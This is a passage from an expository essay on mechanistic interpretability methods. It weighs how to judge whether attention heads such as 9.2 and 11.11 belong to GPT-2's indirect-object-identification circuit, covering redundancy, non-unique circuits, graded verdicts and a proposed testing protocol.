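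Requiring an effect on the output can also exclude parts that explain how the rest of the circuit works. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that when one event depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the first may not depend on the third. In his example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a head can change what a later head does without changing the model's answer.

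An analyst who requires only a specific path to a later component would include such a head. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing leading into it. When he repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, he found earlier features that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

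Knowing where to stop is hard because almost every component has some effect on a later one. Mueller's search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the dataset more than how the model continues a list. He suggests including some of these local effects if the goal is to understand how the model will generalise. If the goal is to edit or prune the model, the parts that directly affect the output may be enough. A path from head 9.2 to the queries of Name Mover 10.0 would be a good reason to include 9.2 if patching that path changed how much 10.0 attends to "Mary", even if later heads compensated.

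A component's proposed role is less likely to fit the evidence by luck if it also predicts what the model will do on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model discards the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it less accurate. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. As a control, they used a middle sentence that mentioned John instead.

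| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IOI prompts | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was correct, and the control shows that the extra sentence alone does not cause the errors. But the result supports the general account of how the model detects repetition, not any particular head. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary", behavior their analysis did not cover. A prediction is evidence for head 9.2 only if it would be different for a circuit without that head.

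This standard may also reject a component that matters but has no simple role. In the acronym task, earlier researchers found that heads 8.11 and 10.10 could each perform either of two roles, depending on the intervention. Zheng and colleagues give each head one of two general labels, based on how much it changes the similarities between tokens, and these two heads received different labels. They explain that their labels reflect what a head mostly does across many prompts, while the earlier work tested what it can do. Both heads are in the published circuit, so analyses can assign different roles to a head even when its membership in the circuit is not in dispute.

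### Combining the standards

Requiring several kinds of evidence protects against the weaknesses of any one test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues recommend this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They cite a framework based on cognitive neuroscience in which an explanation becomes more trustworthy as it passes more kinds of test.

A rule that a component must pass every test would exclude many real ones. Suppose there are five independent tests, and each misses a real component 10% of the time. A real component would then fail at least one test 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If passing any one test were enough, and each test wrongly passed 5% of idle components, the rule would accept 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). In practice, the tests are not independent. Knockouts, path patching and causal scrubbing often use the same corrupted prompts, so a poor choice of prompts can make all three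 give wrong results.

The pattern of passes and failures is also more informative than the number of passes, because some real components should fail certain tests. A backup head should fail a test that knocks out only that head, and a negative head should fail a test that detects only components supporting the answer.

### More than one circuit can pass

All these standards seem to assume there is one correct circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or of two bits. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logic gates that could describe each neuron in these circuits, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

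They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm. A test based on interventions can therefore also fail to identify a unique explanation.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, but only up to about four functions.

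To count as valid, a circuit had to give the right answers but did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in parts that don't affect those answers. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

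The practical question about a disputed head such as 9.2 is whether it is in all, some or none of the circuits that pass. An experimenter can get a rough answer by running the search twice, once with the head forced into the circuit and once with it forced out. If the best circuits from the two searches are equally faithful at the same size, the experimenter can't use faithfulness to decide whether the head belongs. If every circuit found without the head is less faithful, the case for including it is much stronger, although a limited search may have missed a good alternative.

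One pragmatic response to the problem is to treat a circuit as a useful approximation and accept that no single list of members is correct. The analysts would then ask whether adding head 9.2 improves their predictions, or their control over the model, enough to justify another part. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

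This is a reasonable way to decide how large a circuit diagram should be, but some questions about the head have answers that don't depend on which circuit one prefers. For example, the effect of removing head 9.2 is fixed once the model, the prompts and the replacement value are chosen. The pragmatic view also requires a stated purpose, because a small circuit that reproduces the model's behavior on the tested prompts may be a poor guide to its behavior on new ones.

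Another response is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on causal abstraction, which would require researchers to justify each omitted component with causal evidence. An analyst who excludes head 9.2 would then have to test it rather than rely on its absence from an earlier list. This might still leave several acceptable circuits, but it would rule out those that ignore components with clear effects.

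### The problem of redundant causes

Redundancy raises a different difficulty, because a component can contribute to an outcome that does not depend on it. Mueller traces this to the counterfactual theory of causation, which underlies most circuit experiments. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so its breaking depends on neither throw individually. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it *preemption*. Backup heads are preempted causes, since they would perform the Name Movers' function if the Name Movers did not.

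Mueller argues that missing redundant parts can matter even when a search finds most of the circuit, because the omissions may not be random. If models encode some kinds of function redundantly more often than others, knockouts will keep missing those kinds. He accepts that effects in neural networks are continuous, so in many cases a redundant component should still have a small measurable effect. But he points out that researchers then apply a threshold, which again sorts components into members and non-members.

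It is uncertain how often overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that effects usually add up, so each component can still be detected. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, but that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study a narrow set of inputs. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported OR-like connections in GPT-2 small, which are suggestive but not conclusive evidence of overdetermination.

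Mueller would keep counterfactual tests, since other theories of causation are mostly designed for situations where researchers cannot intervene, and in a neural network they can. He recommends intervening in both directions, testing combinations of components, and using more varied data. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. They might seem interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but prompts that contain only one kind of term would distinguish them.

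### Graded verdicts

These objections are good reasons to replace "real" and "not real" with verdicts that describe what the experiments found. The scheme below is a new synthesis of the evidence on these experiments, not an established standard. It assumes that analysts have agreed on a minimum effect size and that all results come from prompts they did not use to form their hypotheses.

| Verdict | Pattern of results |
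| --- | --- |
| Main contributor | Removing the head from the intact model lowers the right answer's score by at least the minimum, with more than one suitable replacement value |
| Minor contributor | The effect is reliable and larger than that of control heads, but below the minimum |
| Backup | The head has little effect in the intact model, but an effect above the minimum once the heads it is supposed to replace are gone. Removing unrelated heads does not reveal the same effect |
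| Negative | Removing the head raises the right answer's score by at least the minimum |
| Active on some inputs only | The effect reaches the minimum on a kind of prompt specified in advance, but not on other kinds |
| Artefact of the method | The head does no more than control heads, either alone or with likely substitutes removed, and a particular setting explains why the search included it |
| Undecided | The results fit both no effect and an effect above the minimum, or sound tests conflict |

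The categories can overlap. Head 10.7 is negative on the IOI task, but it helps the model on ordinary text by suppressing copied words. An artefact can also explain an omission, as it probably does for docstring heads 0.2 and 0.4.

None of these verdicts establishes what the head computes. "Main contributor, role unknown" is a good result, and more accurate than a role inferred from an attention pattern alone. Each verdict applies only to the model, task and prompts tested.

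### Testing heads 9.2 and 11.11

A limited literature search found no published test of either head on the IOI task since Conmy and colleagues reported them in 2023. Both should be considered undecided for now, though neither is likely to make a large direct contribution, since neither stood out when Wang and colleagues measured direct effects.

Before running an experiment, the two sides should write down the prompts, replacement values, metrics, minimum effect and the result they each expect. If they expect the same results, they disagree about what counts as part of the circuit, and no experiment will settle that. If they expect different results, they should write down which results would change their minds.

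The experimenter could explore with ten of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, including the one from the ACDC run, and 70 of their 100 names, and hold out the rest for the final test. New sentences written without a template would make the test more demanding. Mueller similarly recommends evaluation data that differ in controlled ways from the data used for discovery. An experimenter who uses a result on the held-out prompts to revise a hypothesis needs a new set to test the revision.

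A reasonable minimum effect is 2% of the model's logit difference, or 0.07, which matches the cut-off for the published backups. Suppose a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would extend 0.14 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish 0.07 from zero. Narrowing that margin to 0.03 would take about 1,070 prompts. This calculation treats prompts as independent, but prompts from the same template resemble each other, so the experimenter should also report results for each template separately.

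The other 116 heads that are not in the hand-made circuit can serve as controls. With two disputed heads, the corrected significance level is 0.025. A disputed head meets it only if its effect is larger than that of at least 115 of the 116 controls, because the p-value is (1 + 1)/117 = 0.017 if one control matches or exceeds it and (1 + 2)/117 = 0.026 if two do. Some of these controls may belong in the circuit, which would make the comparison stricter.

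The following order puts simple, informative experiments first. The experimenter can use the exploration prompts to refine each test, but should base the verdict on the held-out prompts.

1. **Patch each head exactly.** Replace its output in both directions and measure both the logit difference and the KL divergence. If corrupting the head lowers the logit difference by at least 0.07, it is a main contributor, and if this raises it by that much, the head is negative. If only the KL divergence stands out, the head probably affects words other than the two names. The analysts then need to decide whether the task includes predicting that a name should come next.
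2. **Remove possible substitutes first.** For head 9.2, these are the Name Movers and, in a separate test, the S-Inhibition Heads. For head 11.11, they are the Name Movers and then the two negative heads. If the disputed head's effect rises above 0.07 only after the removal of one of these groups, and not after the removal of equally many unrelated heads, the backup verdict fits.
3. **Separate the paths.** This step applies only to head 9.2, because head 11.11 has no later head to act through. The experimenter should patch the paths separately even if the total effect in step 1 was close to zero, since large opposite effects would rule out the artefact verdict.
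4. **Test a predicted role.** The exploration prompts can suggest a role for each head. For example, suppose head 9.2 seems to copy the name that occurs only once. On prompts with an extra "Mary", its attention should then shift from "Mary" towards "John", relative to ordinary prompts. If it copies names regardless of repetition, the extra mention should leave "Mary" with at least as large a share as before. The wrong prediction would count against the role, but not against an effect found in the earlier steps.
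5. **Look for a condition.** If the effect appears only on some templates, the experimenter should identify what they have in common and write new prompts with and without it. The "active on some inputs only" verdict requires the same difference on the new prompts. For head 9.2, a comparison with film reviews would also be useful, because the head has a known role there.
6. **Return to the search.** If the heads still do no more than the controls, rerun ACDC at the low threshold with different prompts and edge orders. If they enter the circuit only in some of these runs, their original appearance was probably an artefact. If they enter consistently, the experimenter should test their surviving edges in the reduced circuit and in the intact model. An effect found only in the reduced circuit would also support the artefact verdict.

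Head 11.11 seems most likely to turn out to be a minor contributor or an artefact, since Wang and colleagues measured its only route to the output both before and after removing the Name Movers. Head 9.2 is harder to predict because it comes between the S-Inhibition Heads and Name Mover 10.0, and so could influence the answer through a path that nobody has tested.

The experimenter should also set a maximum number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts until the result looks significant would make a false positive more likely. If the confidence interval still includes both zero and 0.07 at the maximum, the dispute remains unsettled, and the published circuit can show the head with a dotted outline and its measured range.
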